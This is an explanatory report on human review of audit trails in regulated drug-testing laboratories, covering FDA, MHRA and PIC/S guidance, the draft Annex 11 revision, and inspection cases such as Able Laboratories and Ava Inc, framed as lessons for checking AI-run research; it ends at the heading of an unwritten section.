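# Human review of audit trails in regulated laboratories, and what it implies for checking the records of AI-run research

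## What an audit trail is and where its review fits in laboratory work

An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated record of who created, changed or deleted data, what changed, when and why. Laboratories that test medicines keep audit trails because their instruments store results as electronic files, and the people who later rely on those files did not watch the work. Each recorded event, such as a changed setting, is an entry. In an audit trail review, a person checks the entries for improper or unexplained changes and documents the check. Drug regulators have expected this for years, so laboratories have had time to learn how well it works. Their experience may also apply to the newer task of having people check the records of AI-run research.

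The practice is based on GxP, a family of "good practice" rules for making, testing and trialling medicines. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers factories and the laboratories that test their batches. Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers non-clinical safety studies, such as toxicity tests in animals, and good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials in people. All of them hold records to the ALCOA standard, under which data should be attributable to the person who produced them, legible, contemporaneous (recorded as the work happened), original or a true copy, and accurate.

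A number means little without context. MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator, gives the example of the figure 3.5, which becomes usable once the record adds that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, with J Smith's name and a date. These details are metadata, data that give other data their context. The audit trail is also metadata, and the regulator treats metadata as an integral part of the original record.

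### One test from sample to reported result

High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) is a common way to measure how much of a substance a sample contains. It is also the worked example in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). Suppose a laboratory must show that a batch of tablets contains 95 to 105 per cent of the labelled dose. The analyst dissolves some tablets in a measured volume of liquid and prepares a second solution, the standard, from a known amount of the pure drug. The analyst then uses the control software to set up a sequence, the list of vials the instrument will inject.

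A pump drives liquid through a column packed with fine particles, and the instrument injects a little of each solution into the stream. Substances cling to the particles to different degrees, so they leave the column at different times. A detector at the outlet measures a property of the emerging liquid, often how strongly it absorbs ultraviolet light. The software plots the detector's signal against time to produce a chromatogram. Each substance appears on it as a peak, a hump that rises from a roughly flat baseline and falls back to it.

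The area of the hump is proportional to the amount of the substance, and integration is the calculation of that area. The software fixes the times t₁ and t₂ at which the peak starts and ends, draws a baseline b(t) beneath it, and adds up whatever part of the signal s(t) lies above the line:

A = ∫ [s(t) − b(t)] dt, from t₁ to t₂

If the standard has the strength that full-dose tablets would give, the tablets' content in per cent is 100 × A(sample) / A(standard).

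The analyst chooses where to draw the baseline, and a small change can decide whether a batch passes. Suppose the standard has a peak area of 1,000 and the sample has one of 942. The result is 94.2 per cent and the batch fails. If the sample's peak lasts 30 seconds and the analyst lowers the baseline under it by 0.4 signal units, the area grows by 0.4 × 30 = 12, the result becomes 95.4 per cent and the batch passes. A roughly triangular peak of this size would be about 63 units high, so the shift is less than one per cent of its height, and few people would notice it on a printed page.

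In this second calculation, called reintegration, the analyst integrates the same stored signal again with different settings, without taking a new measurement. There can be honest reasons to do this. For example, the software can misplace a baseline when the signal drifts or two peaks overlap. But FDA holds that most analyses should not regularly need reprocessing, and that a laboratory that does reprocess must follow a written procedure and keep every result.

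The invented entries below show what such a run might leave in an audit trail. The columns follow the fields listed in PIC/S (2021), guidance from an international body of medicines inspectorates. For changes to data, the guidance also lists the name of anyone who authorised the change.

| Time | User | Action | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | asmith | Created sequence | none | 8 injections, batch 1234 | not required |
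| 09:05:40 | asmith | Corrected sample weight | 251.0 mg | 215.0 mg | Typing error |
| 10:16:02 | asmith | Stopped injection 5 | running | aborted | Air bubble in pump |
| 11:20:37 | asmith | Calculated result, injection 7 | none | 94.2% | not required |
| 11:31:05 | asmith | Moved baseline, injection 7 | 1.2 units | 0.8 units | Baseline set wrongly |
| 11:31:09 | asmith | Recalculated result, injection 7 | 94.2% | 95.4% | Reintegration |
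| 11:48:50 | asmith | Signed report | unsigned | signed | Author |

The computer fills in every column except the last, which holds the reason. The analyst types the reason or picks it from a list, so the trail records the explanation the analyst chose to give. A reviewer who reads "Baseline set wrongly" still has to open the chromatogram and judge whether the baseline was wrong.

FDA expects the software to save chromatographic data after each injection, including incomplete and aborted ones, rather than only at the end of the set. Otherwise an analyst could see an unwelcome result and discard it before it was permanently recorded. Time stamps also need to be precise enough to show the order of events. Technology Networks' *Audit Trail Requirements for a Digitalized Regulated Laboratory*, an article for laboratory staff and software suppliers, calls stamps that show only hours and minutes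 useless, because many actions can happen within one minute.

### Data-level entries, system-level entries and event logs

Every row in the table is a data-level entry, meaning it records the creation, change or deletion of data, including the settings that turn a signal into a result. System-level entries record events involving the software and its files, such as failed logins, renamed files, new user accounts and changes to access rights. Renaming a file does not change any result, but it may cause a reviewer to miss one.

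Some software keeps data-level and system-level entries in separate audit trails, and some puts them all in a single list. Technology Networks favours separate trails, because a person checking one analysis needs its data-level entries, while the system-level entries suit a periodic check of the whole installation. With a single list and no good search function, the reviewer has to pick the relevant entries out from all the others.

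Much of that "everything else" may come from the event log, the machine's own record of alarms, messages and status changes, such as the pump pressure rising too high, the detector lamp coming on or the connection dropping. An audit trail in the strict sense records what people did. Under PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the European GMP rules on computerised systems, the audit trail captures all manual user interactions and a separate alarm log captures alarms. When a user acknowledges an alarm, that action belongs in both. The draft went out for comment in July 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, and the revision was still in progress in late November 2026.

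The term is also used more broadly. FDA counts instrument status records, communication logs and alert records as audit trails too, though a laboratory may review these at a frequency it sets by risk. Mixing so many kinds of record can make trails harder to inspect. In the Japan Society of Quality Assurance's *Status of Data Integrity (DI) Implementation at GLP Facilities in Various Countries* (2026), a survey with 63 responses, one German respondent described inspecting trails as complex and difficult, and often possible only with the laboratory's help, because the trails tend to document everything.

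Other equipment keeps no trail at all. Survey respondents most commonly said that only some of their facility's instruments have an audit trail, and most respondents with such gaps did not plan to replace the equipment. Some gave cost as the reason. Others said they thought a trail was unnecessary for devices such as balances and centrifuges, or that they used hospital scanners that the makers never designed for regulated studies. These facilities mostly rely on logging who used the instrument and when, and on restricting who can alter the files.

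### Why the trail exists

When analysts correct a figure on paper, they strike out the old one so that it stays readable, write the new one beside it, and add their initials and the date. In a database, a changed number looks the same as an untouched one unless the system records the change. The US rules for good laboratory practice (GLP) applied the paper custom to computers as early as 1978. According to Technology Networks, they required that a change not obscure the original entry, and that the record give the reason, the date and the person responsible. In 1997, a broader US regulation on electronic records called for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. FDA still explains audit trail review by comparing it to assessing cross-outs on paper.

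A printout cannot do the same job because it is static and fixes one version of the result. A stored chromatogram is what regulators call a dynamic record, meaning that the user can move the baseline and reprocess the signal, which changes the size of the peaks. In the example above, the printed report would show a tidy peak and a result of 95.4 per cent, but not that the same signal had given 94.2 per cent eleven minutes earlier.

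The trail matters even more when each result is genuine and the fault lies in which one is reported. FDA prohibits testing into compliance, which means repeating a test until it passes. The practice works because of ordinary measurement error. Suppose a batch truly contains 94.0 per cent of the labelled dose, the lower limit is 95.0, and single measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.0. One test then has a probability of about 0.16 of passing. The probability that at least one of five passes is 1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵, or about 0.58. An analyst who runs up to five tests is therefore more likely than not to get a passing result for a batch that should fail, without falsifying any figures.

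The extra tests can also be mistaken for routine injections made before a run. Analysts inject a standard repeatedly to check that the instrument is precise enough, which is called system suitability testing, and they may make further injections while the instrument settles. FDA has cited firms for injecting the actual sample at this stage. If the trial injection passes, the analyst knows that the official one probably will too. If it fails, the analyst can prepare another sample, and the failure never enters the reported sequence.

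The final report contains nothing false in such a case, so checking its arithmetic will not help. The report omits the number of earlier attempts, which appear mainly in the audit trail as additional injections, aborted runs or a sequence under another name, if the software recorded them. MHRA therefore wants reviewers to ask during routine data review, "is this the only data generated as part of this activity?" It applies the same thinking to reintegration. If someone has repeatedly processed a signal with slightly different settings, the record should show it.

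A laboratory can still set a result aside, for example because an analyst spilled part of the sample or used the wrong solvent. FDA accepts this if the firm documents a scientifically sound justification, but the original result and the investigation stay in the batch record. A reviewer can use the audit trail to compare the firm's justification with what happened at the instrument.

### Who looks at the record after the analyst

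Under GMP, the next person to read a laboratory record is usually a colleague of the analyst who made it. Second-person review is the required check of the record by someone other than that analyst. It covers much more than the audit trail. According to Technology Networks, the reviewer follows the work from sample handling to the reportable value. For the tablets, this would mean checking the weights, sequence, chromatograms, integration and calculation, along with the audit trail entries for that analysis. The reviewer comes from the department that did the work, because judging a baseline requires knowing the method.

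The record then goes to the quality unit, which is independent of production and approves or rejects batches and their records. Authorities differ somewhat on how closely this unit must examine the audit trail. PIC/S expects the department where the data originated to review critical audit trails before batch release, and the quality unit to verify that review where necessary. FDA counts audit trails among the production and control records that the quality unit must review and approve.

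The final decision is whether to release the batch. In the European Union, a Qualified Person makes this decision and certifies each batch before sale. Under the PIC/S draft, any trail review that directly affects release would be available to that person at the time. For the invented tablets, the decision depends on the entry at 11:31:05. If the reviewer accepts the new baseline, the batch can go on sale; otherwise, the result stands at 94.2 per cent and the firm has a failure to investigate.

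GLP has no batch to release. A study director is the scientist responsible for the whole study, including its data, and a separate quality assurance (QA) group audits the work. In the JSQA survey, QA staff most often look at audit trails while inspecting an individual study, and some do so when they audit the final report. At one British facility, the study director must review the full trail and sign for it, while QA reviews a sample. Another British respondent said QA reviews about 10 per cent of runs. The finished study then goes to a regulatory authority, which decides whether to accept it as evidence that a chemical or medicine is safe.

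## What regulators ask reviewers to do

The regulations and guidance that apply to the analyst's colleague, the quality unit and the study director cover three duties that people often confuse. A laboratory has to keep an audit trail, someone has to review it, and the laboratory may have to show that the review works. Meeting one duty does not meet the others. In the tablet example, the software could record the moved baseline at 11:31:05 without anyone ever opening the entry. Or a colleague could read the entry and sign without checking the chromatogram. The laboratory would then have an audit trail and a signed review, but the review could not have caught the fault.

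Most of the detail on audit trail review is in guidance, not law. Manufacturers must follow the regulations in the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), but FDA guidance is not binding. It uses "should" to mark recommendations, and the agency states that firms may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance still matters because it shows how FDA interprets the regulations. Under US statute, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacturing methods or controls fall short of GMP, so poor record review can count against a batch even if the tablets are sound. European GMP annexes have a status between regulations and FDA guidance, since they are official guidance on how to interpret the principles of a binding directive.

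| Text | Status | Keep a trail | Review it | Show that the review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 11.10(e), 1997 | US law | Required | Not covered | Not covered |
| 21 CFR 211.194(a)(8) | US law | Not covered | A second person reviews laboratory records | Not covered |
| PIC/S, Annex 11, clause 9, 2011 | Guidance on EU law | To be considered, by risk | "Regularly" | Not covered |
| FDA, 2018 | Guidance | Expected | On the record's own review schedule | Reliability "proven" |
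| MHRA, 2018 | Guidance | Expected | Where a risk assessment calls for it | Periodic audits of controls |
| PIC/S, PI 041-1, 2021 | Guidance | Expected | Critical trails before batch release | Continuing checks by the quality unit |
| PIC/S, draft Annex 11, 2025 | Draft guidance | Expected in all cases | Targeted, normally before batch release | Periodic check on the conduct of reviews |

### The two US regulations

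Paragraph 11.10(e) of FDA's 1997 regulation on electronic records requires an audit trail of operator actions that create, change or delete electronic records. A change must not obscure the information recorded before it. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record and make it available for FDA to review and copy. The paragraph mentions no reviewer other than FDA, and it does not require anyone at the firm to read the trail.

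That obligation comes from the manufacturing rules. Under 21 CFR 211.194(a)(8), a second person must review the original laboratory records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with established standards, and sign or initial them. The rule does not name audit trails, but FDA treats them as part of the record in its 2018 guidance. Whoever reviews a record under GMP should therefore also review the trail of changes to its data.

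Completeness matters because a report with accurate figures can still leave out earlier injections. FDA says the purpose of second-person review is to ensure that all test results and associated information are appropriately reported.

### "Regularly reviewed" in Annex 11

The European rules on computerised systems are in Annex 11, which the EU shares with PIC/S. The current version took effect on 30 June 2011. Under its three-sentence clause on audit trails, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, building a record of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions into a system. They should document the reason for each change or deletion. The trails need to be available, convertible to a generally intelligible form, and "regularly reviewed".

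The clause does not specify who does the review, what they look for or how often "regularly" is. One laboratory might read its trails before each batch goes on sale and another once a year, and both could claim to comply. Under a separate clause, printouts of records that support batch release should be able to indicate whether any data have changed since the original entry. With such a printout, the person releasing the tablets could see that someone had changed a value, but would still have to find out whether the change was proper.

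Annex 11 also calls for a periodic evaluation of each computerised system. The list includes incidents, upgrades, performance and security, but not the audit trail reviews, so a firm could follow the annex without ever checking whether its reviewers had found anything.

### How MHRA's wording changed

The UK regulator, the MHRA, published more detailed guidance. The first version, issued in January 2015 and updated that March, covered only GMP (MHRA, 2015). A 2016 draft extended it to the other GxP fields (MHRA, 2016) and drew more than 1,300 comments, according to *What's New In MHRA's Revised Data Integrity Guidance* (Unger, 2018). The final version came out in March 2018.

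| Subject | March 2015 | July 2016 draft | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the trail in data review | "Data review must also include a review of relevant metadata, including audit trail" | "Routine data review should include a documented audit trail review" | The 2016 sentence, with the added condition "where this is determined by a risk assessment" |
| Role of quality assurance | Reviews a sample of trails during self-inspection | Has the knowledge and access to review trails during audits | No sampling of trails named; periodic audits of data |
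| Systems with no adequate trail | Upgrade by the end of 2017 | Same deadline, for GMP sites | No general deadline, but firms must be able to show progress |
| Record of the review | Evidence that it took place | Documented review | Statement of whether the reviewer found issues, with date and signature |

The condition added in 2018 matters more than the change from "must" to "should". The 2015 document was also guidance, and elsewhere in it MHRA had already written that audit trail review "should" be part of routine data review. Under the 2016 draft, every routine data review would have included a documented look at the audit trail, whereas the final text allows a laboratory to conclude from a risk assessment that a given system does not need one.

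MHRA made a similar change to the duty to keep a trail. In 2016 it wrote that audit trails should be switched on, but the 2018 sentence covers only the trails that a risk assessment identifies as required. This seems to conflict with another sentence in the same section, which says that systems handling raw data should always be designed to provide audit trails. MHRA most likely means that the system must be able to keep the trail, while the laboratory has some choice over which trails it runs.

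Some of the leniency in the 2018 text dates from 2015, when MHRA accepted that reviewers need not look at every system activity, such as logins and keystrokes. It also accepted exception reports, which list the entries that a validated search finds to meet preset criteria, so that a person reads only those. MHRA had also said by then that it did not expect routine forensic checking.

The final 2018 version is stricter on other points. The 2016 draft expected quality assurance staff to have enough knowledge and system access to examine audit trails, and the final version expects this of reviewers in general. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong must now also record that, and sign and date the statement. This makes a skipped review easier to spot. It does much less to expose a review too shallow to find the faults it was meant to find, because shallow and thorough reviews can both end with the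 same signed statement, "no issues found".

### What the 2018 text asks for

In its final guidance, MHRA asks for systems that keep an appropriate level of control, and for periodic audits that can detect "opportunities for data integrity failures". An auditor would look, for example, for an analyst account that can delete files, whether or not anyone has used it to do so. The agency states in paragraph 3.5 that it does not expect "a forensic approach to data checking on a routine basis", which would mean treating each record as an investigator treats evidence in a suspected fraud.

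Paragraph 6.13 makes audit trail review a conditional duty. The laboratory may limit the review to GxP-relevant trails, and the reviewer can work from a list of relevant entries or an exception report. Paragraph 6.15 covers the review of data as a whole. The laboratory needs a written procedure for this review and a second procedure for handling any error or omission a reviewer finds. Corrections must leave the original record visible.

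Much then depends on the risk assessment, in which MHRA separates how much the data matter from how easily someone could tamper with them. Data matter more when an important decision depends on them. They are more vulnerable when people could delete, amend or exclude them without authorisation and with little chance of detection, and when the work is complex and its outcome subjective. The tablet test is high-risk in both respects, because its result determines whether the batch can go on sale and the analyst judges where the baseline belongs. MHRA accepts less effort where data have less impact and nobody could amend them without high-level system access or specialist software.

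The weakness of this arrangement is that the laboratory does its own assessment. A firm that underestimates how easily its analysts can reprocess a signal will review too little, and its paperwork will still be in order. MHRA does warn against one form of this mistake, which is relying too heavily on a system's validation.

### Where FDA differs

FDA's 2018 guidance covers audit trail review in questions 7 and 8. The people who already review a record should also review its audit trail (question 7). If the regulations set a review schedule for the data, the same schedule applies to the audit trail (question 8). FDA cites one rule that requires review after each significant step in manufacture, processing, packing or holding, and another that requires review before batch release. The firm chooses its own schedule only if the regulations don't set one, using a risk assessment that covers how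 critical the data are, what controls exist and how product quality might suffer.

Under MHRA's approach, a risk assessment can determine whether a documented audit trail review takes place at all, whereas under FDA's it mainly determines how often the review takes place, and only where the regulations don't specify a frequency.

This difference matters little for the tablet test. FDA would expect a colleague to read the entries about the moved baseline along with the rest of the record, and any sensible risk assessment under the MHRA guidance would lead to the same review. The difference matters more for low-risk systems, such as an instrument whose settings are locked and whose stored files only an independent administrator can alter. Under the MHRA guidance, a laboratory could document those controls and leave the audit trail out of routine review. Under FDA's, if the result supports the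 release of a batch, the laboratory would still be expected to review the trail of changes to that result before release. That review may be very short, since there should be few changes to read.

FDA also goes further on the duty to show that the review works, writing that a firm's approach should ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven". The guidance does not define "proven" or describe a test. Signed review forms alone do not prove that the review is reliable. To measure reliability, a laboratory would need cases in which it already knows the right answer, such as copies of real records with improper changes planted in them.

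Even a good score on a test with planted improper changes supports only a modest claim about the reviewer. A reviewer who misses a share m of improper changes will find all n planted ones with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 9.5 per cent and 30 planted changes, this is 0.905³⁰, or about 0.05. A perfect score on 30 changes is therefore reasonable evidence that the reviewer misses fewer than about one in ten. Showing a miss rate below one in a hundred would take a perfect score on about 300. Both figures assume that the planted changes are as hard to spot as real ones.

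The periodic audit is the closest thing in the MHRA guidance to a test of reviewers. It might verify that existing controls are effective. MHRA suggests that auditors ask, for instance, whether anyone has asked the IT department to amend data after the review. That is a good way to find changes made without the reviewer's knowledge, but it does not measure how well the reviewer reads.

### Inspectors, safety studies and clinical trials

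The 2021 PIC/S guidance, PI 041-1, is primarily for inspectors, according to *PIC/S*, a note on the final version from the trade publisher GMP Publishing. PIC/S wants critical audit trails reviewed before batch release, while non-critical ones can wait for a system review at a set interval. Where permissions prevent users from changing parameters or data, PIC/S accepts that the related trails may not need detailed review, which is close to MHRA's view of low-risk systems.

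PI 041-1 specifies the reviewer's instructions in more detail than the other texts do. The written procedure should describe in detail how to review a trail, what to look for and how to search. Reviewers should also check whether the system holds relevant data that nobody reported. Beyond this routine work, the quality unit should run a continuing programme of trail reviews, some chosen at random and some by risk, to verify that controls work and that staff follow the review procedure. This partly restores the sampling by quality assurance that MHRA described in 2015 and later dropped.

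PIC/S also advises inspectors to test the software by checking that the audit trail records known changes and deletions. The section on data review does not describe a similar test for reviewers, in which a firm would check whether they notice a known improper change.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose GLP principles many countries share, issued an advisory document on data integrity for non-clinical safety studies in September 2021. The MHRA inspectorate led its development (MHRA, *Updated data integrity requirements for GLP Monitoring Programme members*, 2021). The document now takes precedence over MHRA's 2018 guidance for GLP work in Britain, according to the web page for that guidance (MHRA, *Guidance on GxP data integrity*, 2018).

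Clinical trials have no batch release to serve as a deadline for audit trail review. MHRA (2019) clarified that the trial's own risk assessment determines whether a review is needed and how extensive it should be, so the requirements could reasonably differ between two trials that use the same database software. The European Medicines Agency's 2023 guideline on computerised systems in clinical trials likewise calls for risk-based reviews specific to each trial, with the emphasis on critical data.

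### The 2022 case for rewriting Annex 11

By 2022 the European inspectors had concluded that their own clause was inadequate. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 11* (2022), which the agency's inspectors agreed with PIC/S, lists what a new version should fix. Items 18 to 24 concern audit trails, and item 21 reads, "The concept and purpose of audit trail review is inadequately described."

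The inspectors proposed defining the purpose of the review as checking the integrity of manual changes. A reviewer would verify the reason for a change and look for changes made on unusual dates, at unusual hours or by unusual users. The timing and user checks are easy to automate because the trail already holds the date, time and name. In the tablet example, the usual analyst moved the baseline late on an ordinary morning, so only the check on the reason could have led a reviewer to question it.

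Items 18 to 20 concern the duty to keep an audit trail. Item 18 would make trails mandatory, rather than something to consider based on risk, on critical systems where people can change data or settings by hand. The inspectors added that "any grace period within this area has long expired". Item 19 calls for every old value to stay visible and for the system to ask the user the reason for a change, unless the field was empty before or the reason is obvious. Item 20 would stop anyone who works on the system, including privileged users, from editing the trail or turning it off.

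In item 23, the inspectors wanted the audit trail to record the full set of events around a correction, including any software warning that prompted it. Suppose an analyst types a sample weight of 251.0 mg, the software warns that the figure is inconsistent with other data, and the analyst changes it to 215.0 mg, giving the reason "Typing error". The warning then disappears. A trail that kept only the final weight would omit the whole episode, and one that kept both weights would still omit what prompted the correction. A reviewer would read "Typing error" rather differently after learning about the warning.

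Item 22, on how often to review, gives an example from a sterile filling room. Staff keep the air pressure higher inside than outside so that contaminated air does not flow in, and an alarm sounds if the difference falls too low. Someone who changed the alarm limit could silence the warning without restoring the pressure. The inspectors wanted audit trails for such critical settings to be reviewed as part of batch release.

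The last item concerns the volume of alarm and event data. The inspectors noted that many systems generate a vast amount of it and often mix it with audit trail entries. Alarms may need their own logs and reviews, and users should at least be able to sort them from the audit trail entries. The inclusion of such a modest request suggests that the inspectors had seen systems that could not do this.

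### What the 2025 draft would change

The draft from PIC/S and the European Commission replaces the phrase "regularly reviewed" with several clauses. Under clause 12.4, the software should let every user search and sort the trail by who, what, when and why, or export it to a tool that can. Clause 12.5 requires a documented procedure for each system or type of system, stating who reviews, what they review and when. It also encourages the use of tools and calls for a full investigation of any significant variation from what the reviewer expected. Clause 12.6 requires a reviewer who was not directly involved in the activities under review.

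Clause 12.7, which sets the scope of review, opens with a sentence that has no counterpart in the 2011 annex: "Reviewing all entries in an audit trail record may not be effective." Under the clause, reviews should be targeted according to risk and fitted to the local process. They should look for deliberate or accidental changes that indicate a breach of GMP, including repeated activities, errors, omissions and unauthorised departures from the process. "Repetition of activities" would cover testing into compliance. Verifying the reason for each change is a key element, as the concept paper had proposed. The clause does not mention the paper's unusual dates, hours and users, but the clause's list is open-ended.

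The sentence in clause 12.7 about reading everything goes further than MHRA's 2015 position. MHRA had said that reviewers need not look at every system activity. Clause 12.7 suggests that a reviewer who reads every entry may do the job badly, but it gives no evidence for this and no number of entries at which it starts to apply. The word "may" leaves room for a laboratory with short trails, like the seven-line example of the tablet test, to go on reading them in full.

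Under clause 12.8, reviews should take place before batch release, unless the firm can justify the risk of detecting an unwarranted change only after release. This brings the European text closer to FDA's. Separate periodic reviews of the alarm log check whether authorised users acknowledged alarms in time and acted properly.

The draft is weaker on showing that reviews work. Its clause on periodic review would have firms follow up the "conduct of, and actions from" audit trail reviews. A firm could satisfy it by showing that the reviews took place and that someone dealt with the findings, without estimating how many improper changes its reviewers missed. Pharmaceutical Online reports that the parallel draft Annex 22 on AI would, in some circumstances, have firms monitor the consistent performance of operators who check a model's output. The draft Annex 11 does require a firm to prove and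 document that any alternative practice it wants to use gives the same or a higher level of control. Without a measured detection rate for the standard review, though, it is hard to see what the firm would compare its alternative with.

### Comments and current status

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference in April 2026 that the drafting group had classified around 2,900 comments on Annex 11, while the new annex on AI attracted roughly 1,300. Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency told the conference that stakeholders strongly supported the general direction of the GMP revisions. That support was for modernising the rules as a whole, so it does not show that stakeholders agreed with clause 12.7. Paris does not break down the Annex 11 comments by clause.

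The final text of Annex 11 has not appeared. The EMA concept paper planned a draft for December 2024 and publication in June 2026, but the draft came seven months late. In April the group expected to finish reviewing the comments over the summer. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a summary of the inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for Annex 11. For another chapter with the same target, the plan itself, EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, defines the task as giving the European Commission a final text. If the same is true of Annex 11, publication would come later still.

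The revision was still in progress on 25 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, so the wording of clause 12.7 could change. Until a new version takes effect, the 2011 clause still applies in the EU, together with the agency's published questions and answers on data integrity, parts of which the revision should replace.

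## What inspectors find when review is skipped or shallow

A laboratory skips audit trail review when nobody opens the trail. Shallow review is harder to recognise, because someone has signed for a check that could not have found the faults it was meant to find. A review is shallow if the reviewer would have seen nothing different had an analyst tampered with the data.

Most of the public evidence comes from inspections. FDA investigators list the conditions they object to on a Form 483, and the firm can reply. The agency may then send a warning letter listing the violations and the shortcomings of the reply. MHRA has published collections of deficiencies without naming the firms. Both agencies tend to describe a laboratory's records in more detail than the signatures on them, so it is often unclear whether a reviewer's signature covered the audit trail or only the results.

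### Able Laboratories, 2005

Able Laboratories made generic medicines in Cranbury, New Jersey. McDowall (2025) writes in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* that the firm had passed several FDA inspections for new products because the inspectors concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate. A whistleblower then prompted another inspection, which four FDA inspectors carried out over 29 days between 2 May and 1 July 2005.

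The audit trail in Able's HPLC software had been on since installation and nobody could disable it, so it kept recording while staff replaced failing results with passing ones. The original results often differed greatly from the reported ones. FDA (2005) reported on the Form 483 that the quality unit had released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails.

| Product and test | First result | Reported result |
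|---|---|---|
| Atenolol 25 mg: share of one tablet's dose that dissolved (limit: at least 85%) | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin 0.4 mg: drug content | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen: propoxyphene at one point in the powder blend | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Prochlorperazine 2.5 mg: unknown impurities after 12 months | 0.52% and 0.73% | 0.04% |

Staff got from the results in the first column to those in the second by taking new samples, injecting the old ones again, swapping vials or reprocessing the signal. For one batch of propoxyphene tablets, an analyst changed the sample weight entered in the software until the result passed. The software calculates drug content from the signal and the entered weight, so a lower weight gives a higher result. The reported content of that sample rose from 89.9 to 95.9 per cent, and entering a weight about 6 per cent too low would have been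 enough to cause that rise.

For another batch, someone cut and pasted the headers on the printed chromatograms, which FDA explained made all the injections appear to be in sequence during review. A colleague could have read every page of the printout carefully and found nothing, but inspectors found the failing results still in the electronic files. Chromatography Online's *How Able Are You* notes that the system held all the data needed to uncover the mismatch between the paper and electronic records.

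FDA had also relied on Able's paperwork. In March 2004 the firm asked permission to stop testing whether the powder for one product was evenly mixed, and the agency agreed that September. Able's application left out the initial failing results for a dozen batches, which inspectors later listed. After the 2005 inspection began, Able stopped production, recalled all 3,184 batches of its products and withdrew at least five approved or pending applications, and by October it was bankrupt.

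The criminal cases explain why nobody in the quality unit had reported the falsification. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that six quality control employees had pleaded guilty to conspiracy by August 2007. They described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company". FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012), an order barring Able's former head of quality from working for drug applicants for five years, states that he supervised the falsification of test data himself. He ran both quality control and quality assurance and had as many as 100 people under him.

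A rule requiring audit trail review would have done little good if the reviewer had reported the findings to him. But the pasted headers suggest that the forgers expected some readers of the paper records not to know about the scheme. An honest reviewer with access to the electronic files could have seen the failing results, but would have needed someone outside the department to report them to.

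McDowall calls the Able inspection the first in which FDA cited a firm for not reviewing audit trail entries. The agency then added a data integrity audit to its instructions for pre-approval inspections. It trained its inspectors in data integrity before the new instructions took effect in 2012.

### Trails with nothing to read

The entries existed at Able, but in other laboratories even a diligent reviewer would have had little or nothing to read. In a talk reported in FDAnews' *Problems With Quality Control Unit Top 483 Observations*, Brooke Higgins, an FDA policy adviser, said inspectors had seen audit trails turned off and staff sharing passwords. MHRA's examples from its 2016 inspections include HPLC software that let users change the default audit trail and the setting that required them to enter a comment, so a reviewer there might have read a trail whose contents the analysts had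 chosen.

Some instruments have no audit trail. At Guangxi Yulin Pharmaceutical in China, FDA found ultraviolet and infrared instruments on which analysts could alter or delete records without detection, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter*. The agency put all products from the site on an import alert, which lets US officials detain them at the border without examining them.

A gap in a working trail is easier to overlook. In October 2025 FDA inspected Ava Inc, a manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois. The audit trail of its infrared spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by the infrared light they absorb, showed no activity from 23 to 30 September, but the paper usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on the spectrometer that week. An analyst told the inspectors that the system crashed often. In its warning letter, *Ava Inc* (2026), FDA criticised the firm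 for not working out what earlier crashes had affected, but did not accuse anyone of turning the trail off.

A reviewer who read only the audit trail would probably have assumed there was no activity during the blank week. The inspectors noticed the problem by comparing two records that should have agreed.

### Trails that nobody opens

A year after Able, FDA found much the same problem at Concord Laboratories. The July 2006 warning letter cited unauthorised changes and a failure to review the audit trail, according to R&D World. Laboratory managers shared a password, so reviewing the audit trail would have revealed the changes but might not have identified who made them.

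Some firms leave the audit trail out of their data review. Ofni Systems' *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer*, a repost of an FDA letter, describes a firm where every analyst had administrator rights and could overwrite or delete original HPLC files. The firm reviewed its laboratory data but not the audit trail or revision history. In another FDA letter that Ofni Systems reposts, investigators read the audit trails of two instruments used on sterile products and found that operators had deleted at least six tests. The firm then examined the trails further and found 25 deleted results.

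Ava had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails or raw instrument data before batch release. Its analysts had been making trial injections of real product samples. On a gas chromatograph, which separates substances as vapours, a trial injection of one product gave a result above the limit. The analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the test from another vial position and got a passing result. The firm reported the pass and did not investigate the failure. On an HPLC instrument, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the firm reported the more favourable result.

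FDA found the chromatograms by checking vial positions that analysts reserved for trials. The system's activity log recorded runs from one such position between October 2023 and October 2025. The agency redacted the number, but a reviewer who searched the log for that position could have seen the pattern. Inspectors also found deleted gas chromatography sequences in the computer's recycle bin, including some for system suitability and stability tests.

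Ava's written procedure for gas chromatography required analysts to make a trial injection that was "not processed as a part of raw data". A reviewer who checked only whether the analyst had followed the procedure would therefore have approved the work. The firm had dropped the requirement for its HPLC instruments in 2022, so analysts who still made trial injections on them were breaking the firm's own rules. FDA objected in both cases because a laboratory must keep and review all data from product samples.

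In *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on its inspectorate's blog, Britain's MHRA also calls trial injections a recurrent reason for regulatory action. The agency was especially concerned about laboratories that injected the product itself and then discarded the result or kept it in a separate file structure. A reviewer who opens only the official folder would not see those results. The inspectorate advised laboratories to reconcile their sample runs periodically to confirm that nobody had concealed or modified any.

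### Reviewers with the wrong record or too little training

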